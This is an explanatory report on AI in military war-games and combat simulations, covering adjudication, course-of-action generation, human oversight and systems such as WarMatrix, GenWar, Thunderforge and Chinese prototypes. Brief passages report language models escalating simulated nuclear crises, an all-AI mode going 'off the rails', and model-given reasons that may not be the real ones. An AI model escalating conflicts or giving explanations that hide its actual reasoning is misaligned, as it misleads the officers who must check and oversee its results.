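# Military war-gaming and simulation with AI, and whether people can understand the results

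## What war-games and combat simulations are, and what AI does in them

A war-game is a structured exercise in which players on opposing sides make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the results of military actions from rules and data, with or without human players. Armed forces use both to test plans, compare weapons and train officers, and they are now adding AI to both. People often confuse the two or mistake them for forecasts.

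### One strait crossing, three methods

Suppose an invasion fleet is about to cross a strait. In a war-game, one group of officers commands the fleet and another commands the defence. The defenders must decide whether to fire their long-range missiles at the first wave or keep them for the second. An umpire tells both sides what the missiles hit, and the attackers decide whether to go on with their remaining ships. The game produces a record of the players' choices and the reasons they gave for them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a report on a game of this kind about Taiwan in January 2023. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *The First Battle of the Next War*, report that it was played 24 times. In most of the games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

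A combat simulation can model the same crossing without anyone having to deliberate. An analyst enters the number of ships, their speed, the missiles' range, the chance that a missile gets past the ships' defences and a rule for who fires at whom. The program simulates the battle step by step and returns a number, such as how many transports reach the beach. The analyst can change one input and run it again.

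A forecast is a claim about the real world. An analyst who puts the chance of an invasion before 2030 at one in ten can turn out to be well or badly calibrated. The war-game and the simulation both assume the invasion happens, so even a hundred defensive victories would not show how likely an invasion is. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists "not predictive" among the limitations of war-games, because a game yields insights that need further analysis before they support a conclusion.

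Appleget, Kline and Burks, who teach at the US Naval Postgraduate School, complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense think war-games are computer simulations that produce statistics. They want the department to use war-games and simulations together, and describe how army analysts do it. Officers first play a game with units that have new equipment, which shows how those units would fight. Analysts then write the manoeuvres into a simulation, which produces the quantitative results. They also point out that simulations built around firepower deal poorly with counterinsurgency and competition short of war.

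### Games that teach, explore or test

Some war-games are meant to teach their players, as when an officer learns from losing a simulated convoy. Others are meant to answer a sponsor's question, and NATO calls these analytic. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, divide analytic games into two kinds. Some explore a new problem, and designers may play them only once or twice. Others are meant to be played many times so that an analyst can draw inferences from the pattern of results.

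League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reserve the word "analytic" for games built like experiments, which hold some variables fixed, change others and repeat the play often enough to test a hypothesis. Most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed don't meet this standard because they have too few plays and no proper baseline for comparison. This is mostly because senior officers are expensive to gather, but also because no two groups of them are alike and a player who has seen the scenario cannot come to it fresh a second time. These difficulties explain much of the appeal of AI players.

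### Adjudication, courses of action and chance

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves, and it can be done by an umpire, a rule or a model. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the choice between rules and umpires back to Kriegsspiel, the war-game of the 1820s, which settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires used their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow. Both methods are still used. In rigid adjudication the rules decide the result, in free adjudication the umpire decides from experience, and in semi-rigid adjudication the umpire may overrule the rules. Rigid rules limit the umpire's bias but work poorly for moves that their designer did not foresee. Epstein also cites the war-gamer Stephen Downes-Martin, who considers the umpire the dominant player in any game because whoever rules on the moves controls the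 reality that everyone else sees.

A course of action is one candidate plan for reaching a military objective. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's planning process in seven steps. The staff develops several courses of action in the third step, war-games them in the fourth, and then compares them before the commander approves one. The whole process takes days or weeks. US joint doctrine asks planners to play each course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and the most dangerous one, so three plans need six games. Appleget and colleagues report that a staff manages one at best, the commander's favourite plan against the most likely response, so a tool that made games easier to run would be useful.

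Simulations raise a different problem of repetition, because two runs (complete executions from start to end) with identical inputs can end differently. If a missile has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, for example, the program draws a random number to decide each shot. Each run shows only one of the battles the model could produce, so analysts run it many times and look at the spread of results. Suppose the defence wins a share *p* of all possible battles in the model. The share it wins in *n* independent runs typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the standard error, and halving it takes four times as many runs. If *p* is 0.6, the standard error is 10 percentage points after 24 runs and 1 point after 2,400.

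The formula measures only random error. If the analyst has entered a 70 per cent hit rate for a missile that hits half the time, more runs will bring the estimate closer to the wrong answer. League and Dawson make the same point about AI players using the example of a butcher with a thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still too high.

### Two kinds of AI

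A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its information about a particular war-game comes from what its operators give it, which is mostly text. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such setup. A program keeps a history of the game as an ordered list of text entries. Each player is a language model with a persona, such as a lawyer, that receives the history and writes what it would do. A language model acting as umpire then writes what could reasonably follow, and the program adds this to the history for the next turn. The models' answers usually involve some chance, so the same history can lead to different moves.

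In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The designer supplies a simulated battle and a score, for example one point for each transport sunk and minus one for each missile battery lost. At first the program acts more or less at random. After each run, training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, and over many runs this shapes a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. The opponent can be another copy of the same program. This method, called self-play, has produced very strong players of chess, Go and poker. Training rewards only what the score counts, so if missiles left over at the end earn no points, the program is not trained to save any.

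### The jobs

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military AI should name the system in question, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. War-gaming supports their argument, since a clumsy scenario draft wastes an afternoon of a designer's time, while a bad ruling can change who wins.

Panda and Reddie think AI is most immediately useful for writing scenarios. A game needs a political background, intelligence reports, and a supply of new events that the control team can use to pressure the players. Language models can draft all of this, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and check the scenario for contradictions before play begins.

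A second job for AI is translating plain-English orders into commands that a combat simulation accepts. These simulations require exact inputs, and experienced soldiers need long training to operate some of them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* presents GenWar, which uses a language model for this job, as a chat interface to AFSIM, a US government combat simulation. The simulation still computes the battle, but if the model mistranslates an order, the simulation will correctly calculate the results of a plan that nobody proposed, and users can't detect the error from the numbers alone.

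AI can also play a side, usually the enemy, advise the human players, or adjudicate. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* calls adjudication perhaps the hardest task for a language model, because the umpire must build one coherent story out of conflicting plans. Common faults included rulings that repeated earlier text or invented plans the players had never made. *From Strategy to Code*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes trials in which an AI system was good at teaching a war-game but less accurate at carrying it out. The system followed the rules much better once the testers had put them into a structured format.

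Epstein measured how consistently such an umpire rules. For 378 player actions from nine scripted games, AI umpires set the number that each die roll had to reach. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the umpire changed that number. When the same umpire ruled on the same actions a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed if it started from a rulebook number that it could adjust, and 14 to 16 per cent changed if it had no rulebook number. Epstein did not measure whether the rulings were right.

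Machine speed, which means producing results faster than people can examine them, matters most in the search for plans. COA-GPT, an earlier system mentioned in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes a mission in text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. In *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (2022), Johnson, Miller and colleagues sketched two versions of a battle management aid for the US Navy, one for planners with time to spare and one that would recommend moves during a battle.

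A machine can only compare plans it can score. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, store each plan as an objective, a list of forces and a chain of actions, with branches such as "scout first, then strike or withdraw". Their score is half the plan's effectiveness, minus 0.3 times its cost and 0.2 times its risk. Across 50 invented scenarios, they held the friendly plan fixed and let the enemy pick the best of eight replies instead of giving it only one. The friendly side's win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent. The combat model is a toy, so the percentages don't apply outside it, but the drop shows that how good a plan looks depends on how hard someone has searched for a reply to it.

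The last job for AI is to summarise the record of the game. The notes from a single game can run to hundreds of pages, and assessing a large NATO exercise such as Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people, according to NTSA, a US training and simulation association. A language model can sort this material and flag moves that do not fit the player's stated reasons. However, someone who reads only the summary will not see what the model left out.

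### Whether a war-game needs people

A language model that can play one side of a war-game can play all of them, but practitioners disagree about whether the result is still a war-game. Panda and Reddie, responding to experiments in which language models escalated simulated nuclear crises, call all-machine play a category error. They argue that the purpose of a war-game is to study how people think under pressure, whereas all-machine play treats it as a search for the best move and yields data about language models. Human players bring professional habits, tolerance for risk and half-conscious beliefs about the enemy, which come out in the discussion after the game.

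NATO Allied Command Transformation makes the same distinction: thousands of simulated battles may form a powerful data set, but they count as a war-game only if human players make decisions that drive them. Older usage was looser. War-gamer Peter Perla's 1990 definition, as quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, refers only to "players representing the opposing sides". By 2007, Perla had revised the wording to specify "a human player or players", according to opanalytics.ca.

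League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would replace Panda and Reddie's "human" with "decision-maker". They expect people and AI systems to increasingly make strategic decisions together, so a game without AI would leave out part of what it is meant to study. They add that human players are a poor baseline because they are idiosyncratic and impossible to control for. In a set of Napoleonic games, however, their AI-played France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game world. This casts some doubt on their proposal, since a player that recites history is hardly making decisions. They want to find out where recitation stops and reasoning starts.

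League and Dawson disagree less than the phrase "category error" suggests, since they agree that all-machine games reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight. The wider definition does little harm when the question is how an AI adviser behaves in a crisis. It becomes risky when a sponsor wants to know what an enemy general would do and receives a "war-game" report on an exercise that didn't involve a general or anyone like one.

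### Three ways to lose the thread

Any of these tools can produce too much output for people to understand. Each of 2,400 simulated crossings may be easy to follow, but reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take ten working weeks, so in practice someone reads an average and a few examples. Kase and colleagues expected this problem most in cyber operations, where decisions can come faster than people can take them in.

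A plan can also be hard to understand because its logic is unfamiliar, even if it is only one page long. Suppose a search program wins more often when it leaves a port undefended. An officer can read every step and check every number without seeing why this works, and more reading time may not help. The officer needs to know the reason, perhaps that the undefended port draws the enemy fleet into missile range, and whether that reason holds outside the simulation.

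Or people may be unable to inspect the process that produced the result. A language model's ruling can be short and sound entirely conventional even when nobody can establish what caused it, and the reasons the model gives may not be the real ones. This is partly why Panda and Reddie object to all-machine games. An open process helps people find faults. Vidra and colleagues tested whether the framing of a scenario affected their program's plans and found a difference of exactly zero, because the program stored the framing but never used it. They could find the fault because they had kept the scenario, the plan and the score as separate records that a person could open and read.

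## Which armed forces use these tools, and for what

The United States has published more about its AI war-gaming tools than any other country, and even there most are prototypes or have been used in only one or two exercises. Officials and contractors often describe planned tools in the same words as finished ones, so four labels help to distinguish them. A stated aim is what an official or contractor says a tool will do. A prototype is working software that its makers are still developing. In a trial, military staff use the software in a particular exercise or experiment. Regular use means that a headquarters or college depends on it for normal work. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that own the tools or from companies they pay, so it matters who makes each claim.

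### What the Air Force wanted from WarMatrix

WarMatrix is the US Air Force's attempt to join its war-games to its combat simulations. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports a January 2026 description of the old method by Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force strategy official. Staff spend six months to a year preparing both sides, the game can last for weeks, and after each move people sit around a table and decide who won. The process produces only one playthrough, which Lawhead called a "Monte Carlo" of one, referring to methods that run a simulation many times.

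Simulations used to be too slow to decide the outcomes of moves during a war game. Matthew Caffrey, a former chief of war-gaming at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalled in Military Times that the big models could not get through four moves in a week. Panels of experts ruled on the moves instead, and the models were still running after the game had ended. Computer opponents were also weak. Some had trouble moving a tank column down a road, so people known as "pucksters" sat at terminals and moved the enemy's forces.

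On 23 November 2025, Air Force Futures, the directorate that works on future concepts and forces, published a request for information, in which a government asks companies what they could supply before it commits to buying anything. The Air Force's stated aim was a cloud-based "digital sandbox" for hundreds of users and tens of thousands of simulated entities. Each entity would be an AI agent that reacts to events on its own and plays against people, alongside them or against other agents. The Air Force also wanted simulations to run at up to 10,000 times real time, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* gives the figure as 10,000 simulations for every decision.

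The Air Force also wanted AI to propose courses of action, rank them by risk and cost, and draft orders for the one the players chose. Language models would transcribe commanders' discussions and mark who was speaking, which now takes up a lot of an analyst's time. The Air Force wanted all of this to work with AFSIM at every level of classification, through an interface simple enough for any airman to use.

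### What the Air Force has built

By August 2026 the Air Force had a more definite design. The slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix* divide the system into several parts:

- WarEngine is the interface in which people play the game.
- MAGE, the Multi-Agent Generative Engine, uses language models for research, planning and analysis.
- COA Gen uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action.
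- SPySE coordinates the simulations, and a common data layer lets the parts exchange information.

Several existing simulations plug into this structure, AFSIM among them. WarMatrix is therefore mostly connecting tissue, and the older programs still calculate the battles.

In the planning stage of the minimum version, users assemble each side's forces from a database of 22,000 platforms and 1.2 million data points. They then lay out those forces and state their intent in ordinary language, while physics-based models check whether the plan is feasible. In adjudication, AFSIM produces the outcomes and the system logs events so that people can trace them later. The description of this version does not include AI-generated courses of action or play against an AI opponent. The Air Force shows both as separate lines of development on a roadmap that runs to 2032. The first users may therefore have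 met far less AI than the request for information suggests.

The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, its AI-enabled war-gaming system, operationally in GE 26, a two-week war-game in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the service's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part, including leaders of Pacific Air Forces and planners from allied countries. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. The Air Force also called the game an initial test of the operating concept. It said the game produced insights for its Secretary and Chief of Staff on future concepts, capabilities and force design, but gave no examples and no measure of how accurate the adjudication had been.

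### How much time WarMatrix saves

The most quoted figure for WarMatrix comes from the August slides, in which the U.S. Air Force says more than 150 joint and coalition users demonstrated a 70 to 80 per cent cut in development time for war-games and operation plans together. The Air Force has not explained how it measured the cut for either. The number of users matches the attendance at GE 26, but the slides do not link the figure to that game.

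The time saved depends on how long a war-game took before. According to the slides, an old-style war-game takes 12 to 18 months, so a cut of this size would leave roughly two and a half to five and a half months. Lawhead's figure of six months to a year would fall to about five weeks to three and a half months. Either reduction would be a large gain for a planning staff, but it would not show that the new game was as good as the one it replaced, since a team can also save time by checking less.

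In August 2026 Code Metal, a Boston software firm, won an 80 million dollar agreement to develop WarMatrix further. Fore (2026), in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*, reports that the initial version received 17 million dollars and that analyses that once took months should take days. Code Metal (2026) promised planners courses of action "in hours rather than months" in a press release. Both claims are forecasts, because the contract has yet to pay for the work.

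Code Metal also says it can prove mathematically that a model behaves the same after its software transforms the code. If so, the Pentagon could put AI on top of simulations like AFSIM without discarding decades of testing. Revalidating a large combat model is slow and expensive. The proof would cover only the transformation, so any error in the original model would remain.

### Who adjudicates in WarMatrix

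The Air Force has described the human role in several ways. In late 2025 a spokesperson told Defense News, in an article published by Military Times, that WarMatrix would have "human on the loop adjudication". "On the loop" usually means that a machine acts while a person watches and can step in, whereas a machine with a human "in the loop" waits for approval. In January, Heckmann quoted Lawhead on adjudication: "Instead of humans doing it, we can do it virtually". After GE 26, the Air Force said the system kept human judgement central to planning and adjudication. The promise in the August slides was "100% Engagement Adjudication", with AFSIM generating the outcomes.

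These statements can be reconciled. AFSIM might calculate every missile shot while senior officers decide what the losses mean for the campaign and reject results they find absurd. The previous section would call this semi-rigid adjudication, with a simulation in place of the rulebook. But the Air Force has not said publicly who may overrule the simulation, on what grounds, or how often anyone did so at GE 26, so "on the loop" could describe an umpire who examines every surprising result or one who only watches the results come in.

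The service's spokesperson contrasted WarMatrix with the "black box" simulations of the past and promised audit trails that would let people inspect its assumptions and outcomes. The event log in the minimum version is a step towards this, though people would still need time to examine it.

The Air Force planned the first software release for winter 2026 and the second for spring 2027. Versions for sensitive and classified networks are to follow in 2027 and 2028. Lawhead said in January that the Space Force and the Marine Corps were interested. The August slides list Australia's air force, OpenAI and Nvidia in the project's "community of interest", but that is not evidence that they use the software. The Pentagon's cost assessment office had not yet made a decision about its own next-generation war-game.

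Plans for the AI opponent are also at an early stage. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force intends to use the same tools to explore courses of action for the enemy as for its own side. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Studies and Analysis division, spoke about the plans on 30 November 2026, a year after the request for information. He warned that adversaries may think and apply technology differently. He also said that the Air Force does not really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own forces, and suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

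### MAGE at the Naval War College

The most candid account of any WarMatrix component comes from another service, the US Navy. Its Naval War College tried the component, MAGE, in Global 21, the largest war-game in the college's history, which it ran for the US Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that analysts uploaded streams of game data to MAGE, which picked out findings relevant to the game's research questions. The college kept these separate from its human analysts' findings, then compared the two sets.

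This is a sensible way to test such a tool, because people who see the machine's answer first may simply agree with it. The tools had trouble recognising which individual decisions mattered, combining information from different kinds of source, and picking out important developments in a complicated battle. Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of war-game data. Some of the weakness may come from the particular models tested, because the college's staff could use only those available on their secure network.

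Global 21 also used a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard, which helped adjudicators determine whether each side could find and track some of the ships. Such simulations require details that an admiral playing at the operational level would never specify, such as a ship's exact course or the number of missiles in a salvo. A small group of players and adjudicators, called the Battle Watch, supplied these details within the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to keep track of which decisions came from the commanders and which came from the Battle Watch, because a reader of the results could otherwise have credited an admiral with a choice that the Battle Watch made only because the simulation required it.

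Both the simulation and the AI tools required more computing equipment, specialists and floor space. The Air Force's figure for time saved does not account for these extra resources. Compton and colleagues also warn that designers may start to build games around what their models can process, for instance by setting the length of a turn to fit a simulation's running time. Sponsors may then get an answer to the question the software handles best instead of the one they asked.

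### From plain English to an AFSIM run

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a non-profit research centre in Maryland that works for the US government, has built two tools that use language models. GenWar Sim connects the models to AFSIM, while SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, uses them as players.

The case for GenWar Sim is that AFSIM runs fast but is slow to set up. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to enter the forces, their tactics and the terrain. Kelly Diaz, who manages the programme at APL, took a week of AFSIM training and still could not do anything with it.

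A GenWar Sim user describes an action in ordinary English, and a language model converts the description into inputs for AFSIM. AFSIM rejects inputs that make no sense, then calculates the engagement, and the result appears in the chat window. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that a ruling takes about one minute. If the outcome looks wrong, the user can rewind and try something else.

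APL presents the simulation as a guard against the language model's fabrications. Andrew Mara, a senior analyst there, told Breaking Defense that the model cannot land 16 aircraft on the moon, because AFSIM enforces the laws of physics. This is an advantage over a language model that adjudicates by itself, but AFSIM does not catch a mistranslated order that is physically possible.

The model can recommend plans as well as translate them. In a demonstration that APL prepared with fictional locations, a team has to choose five assets for a mission. The players ask the model for recommendations, receive several options and confirm their orders, and the simulation then determines the outcome. The model therefore both suggests the plan and writes it into the simulation. AFSIM can show that a suggested option fails, but not that the model left out a better one.

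AFCEA contrasts the one-minute figure with traditional methods that take months, but Diaz points out that simulation studies lasting three to twelve months work at a very different level of detail. APL does not intend to replace those studies. The one-minute figure also excludes the time needed to build the scenario. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) reports that the laboratory could have a new scenario running in under two weeks.

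Diaz values the speed mainly because it improves discussion. When officers with decades of experience disagree about how to handle a problem, they can run the scenario in the tool and look at the result together. This could expose a bad assumption quickly, but it could also end a useful argument too soon, since people tend to give more weight to a number from a physics-based model than to a colleague's doubts, even when the model omits what worries the colleague.

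AFCEA reports that the GenWar team was already delivering tools to users around the start of 2026, while still working out how to adapt them to different sponsors and networks. GenWar is best described as a prototype with early users, and there is no public account of a command that uses it routinely.

### SAGE and the GenWar Lab

A SAGE game resembles a meeting of the US National Security Council. Language models play some or all of the people at the meeting, and can also play a human participant's staff, foreign governments, enemy leaders or the umpire. One person can therefore practise without other human players. When models play every part, users can run hundreds of games in a few days and look for patterns.

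James Miller, a former undersecretary of defense who now works at APL, admitted that the all-AI mode "loves to go off the rails". He thinks the odd results can still give people ideas, and Mara says the aim is to find recurring patterns and strange outliers that humans should think through. That is a modest claim, and it suits the tool. Anyone who counts how often the simulated enemy backs down and presents the share to a decision-maker is making a much stronger claim.

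Former senior Pentagon officials were among the first to test SAGE. Its functions now look very similar to those of GenWar TTX, the tabletop part of the GenWar Lab at Johns Hopkins APL. GenWar TTX also offers AI advisers and adversary leaders, and APL speaks of running hundreds of games within days. Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, told AFCEA that it is hard to establish how well language models can replicate an adversary. He thinks it would be slightly easier to compare them with the Americans who usually play the enemy. But an AI that passed this easier test might only have reproduced what American officers believe about their opponents.

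Parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have asked APL for versions of both tools that can run on classified networks. Those versions are still in progress. Miller expected the move to be "somewhat straightforward" and said one sponsor wanted it done quickly. APL announced the GenWar Lab in October 2025, and it already exists as a team. A dedicated building on APL's campus was due to open in 2026, but there seem to be no press reports of an opening so far.

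### Thunderforge and Ender's Foundry

Thunderforge is closer to use in an operational headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced the project in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI, a San Francisco company, had won the prototype contract and would use software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. The first customers were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, whose staffs plan for possible wars with China and Russia.

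Thunderforge is meant to have several AI agents, each covering a different area of warfare, criticise the same plan and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (May 2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The command tested some of the functions in a tabletop exercise that June, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces an article from IEEE Spectrum. The project was still at an early stage then, and would "ultimately" have access to the Pentagon's own simulations.

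Seven months later, Tadross and Jonker (2026) still described the simulations as a future capability. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, they write for Scale AI that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight and test each course of action. They also want the commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". If the system worked as they describe, a planning staff would have thousands of results by morning and would have to decide which to examine.

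Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes that every major war-game that uses AI compare staffs who have the tools with staffs who do not, so that the Pentagon can learn what benefit the tools bring. This is an unusual request from a seller, and it suggests that evidence of benefit was still missing in early 2026. Such trials would be most informative if they measured both how fast the staffs finished and whether they could defend their plans under questioning.

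The same paper mentions Ender's Foundry, one of the "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The project is meant to speed up the development of AI-enabled simulation and shorten the path between the people who build simulations and those who use them. It is named after *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel, in which a boy commands what he believes is a simulated war and later learns that the battles were real. On the public evidence, Ender's Foundry is a stated aim with senior backing.

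### Colleges and field experiments

Military colleges have adopted these tools faster than headquarters have, probably because a mistake in a classroom does little harm. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes five connected tools in place at the US Army's Command and General Staff College by the autumn of 2025. One is a language model that holds the whole exercise scenario, the relevant doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of probabilities for missile engagements. The tables are a good idea, since Epstein's AI umpires ruled more consistently when they started from a number in a rulebook.

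The US Army War College uses language models to write scenarios. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, describes a multi-year effort to build a game in which students practise designing campaigns. The game takes inspiration from the free-adjudication Kriegsspiel of the nineteenth century. Wargaming Weekly reports in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)* that an Army air defence unit built its own AI tool after it noticed that its usual war-gaming method produced unrealistic estimates of casualties and lost equipment.

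The Army has also used COA-GPT in the field. Soldiers worked with the program, which drafts courses of action within seconds, in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence, the service's largest experiment. According to the official military news release *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (DVIDS), leaders could direct the AI by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings about what they want. The Army says the program could shorten planning from days or hours to seconds, but the commander's staff still has to war-game and compare the drafts. The researchers call COA-GPT an experimental testbed and plan to study which skills human planners will need once a machine does the drafting.

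In October 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported plans for selected Marines and members of other services to play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The players would also have a language model to help them review their games. The tournament would show whether the AI can beat people at the simulation, but not whether it fights like any real enemy, which is the harder problem Mather described.

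The CIA has its own research project with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The project uses Snow Globe, the system that ran the open-ended games with language-model personas described in the previous section. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes games in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. The researchers used these games to study how humans and AI work together.

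### China

Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a system on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The developers say it can assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, or about 208 a second. At that rate, the assessments are probably quick estimates, because running a long, detailed combat simulation for each scenario would require a great many computers working in parallel. This is evidence of research at a university with links to the defence industry, but it does not show whether any Chinese headquarters uses the system or whether the assessments are any good.

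The other is a "virtual commander" at the joint operations college of China's National Defence University, which the South China Morning Post reported in June 2024. Researchers built it to stand in for a senior human commander in large computer war-games, and they confined it to the laboratory. This report carries more weight than the one from Xi'an because the National Defence University belongs to the armed forces and trains their senior officers. But it too relies on the researchers' own account of their work, so both systems are best treated as reported prototypes.

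China also has standards for "intelligent wargaming", which are the subject of an article listed in Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*. Standards may be a better sign of intent than a virtual general, since an organisation has little reason to write them for a single experiment.

The US Air Force has its own reason to care about how Chinese commanders decide. Losey reports that David Deptula, a retired general, said China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. Simulating its decisions could therefore be especially useful, but the lack of a recent war to compare against would also make the results especially hard to check.

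### NATO and Britain

NATO's interest in AI for training and simulation is well documented, but its use of AI in actual war-games is mostly experimental. In the Joint Warfare Centre's trials, described in the previous section, an AI system was better at teaching a game than at running one. The alliance has also begun a programme of multi-level war-games about the Arctic. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)*, in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026), listed an August article on the programme under a heading about AI in NATO's Arctic war-gaming. The heading connects AI with the programme but doesn't show whether AI plays a side, writes the scenarios or only helps with the notes.

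In June 2026 the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University in Virginia ran an Arctic game with defence attachés from NATO countries and had an AI play Russia. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the AI behaved coherently across several domains of state power. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia agreed on some of its strengths and faults, but their concerns differed widely in other areas.

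The organisers used expert judgement because they had no Russian officials to compare the AI with. This was reasonable and goes further than most demonstrations. But specialists can only judge whether the behaviour fits what they already expect of Russia, so an AI might have scored well for repeating the common view of Moscow and lost marks for anticipating a real surprise. Although attachés from the alliance took part, this was a university trial and not a NATO system.

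In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study by Anna Knack and Rosamund Powell of where AI might help in designing, playing and analysing war games. They carried it out for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The study is good evidence that British defence scientists took the subject seriously early on, but it does not by itself show that any such system was in service.

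A more recent British project has the narrower goal of recording and transcribing defence war-games automatically. HMGCC, a government engineering centre that works on national security, has asked outside firms and researchers for a way to do this. Wargaming Weekly notes that Rex Brynen, a Canadian political scientist and war-game designer, had reservations about the project. The US Air Force asked for a nearly identical tool in its request for information. Transcription attracts less attention than virtual commanders, but its results are easier to check than most of the outputs in this section, because people can compare a transcript with the recording.

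### The systems compared

A dash means that the accounts above leave the point open.

| System | Owner | Purpose | AI method | Status | Human's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WarMatrix | US Air Force | Prepare, play and adjudicate war-games | Language models; reinforcement learning and game theory for finding plans | Trial at GE 26, March 2026; first release planned for winter 2026 | "On the loop" in adjudication (2025); central to planning and adjudication (2026) |
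| MAGE | US Air Force | Find important points in game records | Language models | Trial at Global 21 | Analysts produce their own findings and compare |
| GenWar Sim | Johns Hopkins APL | Turn plain English into AFSIM runs | Language model as translator and adviser | Prototype with early users | Gives orders, judges results, tries again |
| SAGE and GenWar TTX | Johns Hopkins APL | Practise and explore policy crises | Language models as players, advisers and umpire | Prototype | Plays some roles, or only studies the results |
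| Thunderforge | US Defense Innovation Unit | Draft and criticise war plans | Language-model agents; simulations to follow | Trial, June 2025 | "On the loop", according to the contractor |
| Ender's Foundry | Pentagon | Speed up AI-enabled simulation | – | Stated aim | – |
| COA-GPT | US Army | Draft and compare courses of action | Generative AI | Trial, July 2026 | Directs the AI and compares its options |
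| Staff college tools | US Army | Teach planning and war-gaming | Language model with doctrine and probability tables | In place at the college by autumn 2025 | – |
| Mindgame | US Marine Corps | Practise against an AI enemy | AI-controlled opponent; language model for review | Trial announced October 2026 | Plays against the AI |
| Snow Globe | In-Q-Tel, with the CIA | Study how people and AI work together | Language models as players | Research trials | Plays alongside the AI or against it |
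| DeepSeek-based system | Xi'an Technological University | Assess battlefield scenarios | Language model | Reported prototype | – |
| "Virtual commander" | China's National Defence University | Replace a senior commander in computer war-games | – | Reported laboratory prototype | – |
| Arctic attaché game | George Mason University | Test an AI as Russia | AI player | Trial, June 2026 | Plays, and judges the AI's plausibility |
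| Transcription project | HMGCC, Britain | Record and transcribe war-games | Automatic transcription | Stated aim | – |

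## How a simulated war runs faster than people can follow

A simulation runs at machine speed when it produces results faster than its readers can examine them. The backlog grows by the difference between the two rates, so it depends on how long people spend on each result as well as on how fast the computer is. If a program finishes a run every four minutes, an officer who reads a one-page summary of each run in two minutes keeps up, but an officer who spends ten minutes with the map of each battle ends an eight-hour day with 72 battles unexamined.

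### Four speeds

People who advertise fast simulation may mean any of four things. The speed of one run is the simulated time divided by the real time it takes, so a computer that simulates a 30-day campaign in three days runs at ten times real time. The speed of a batch is the number of runs finished per hour, which also depends on how many computers share the work. The speed of a game with human players depends on how quickly they talk and write orders. The speed of a decision depends on the total time from asking a question to acting on the answer.

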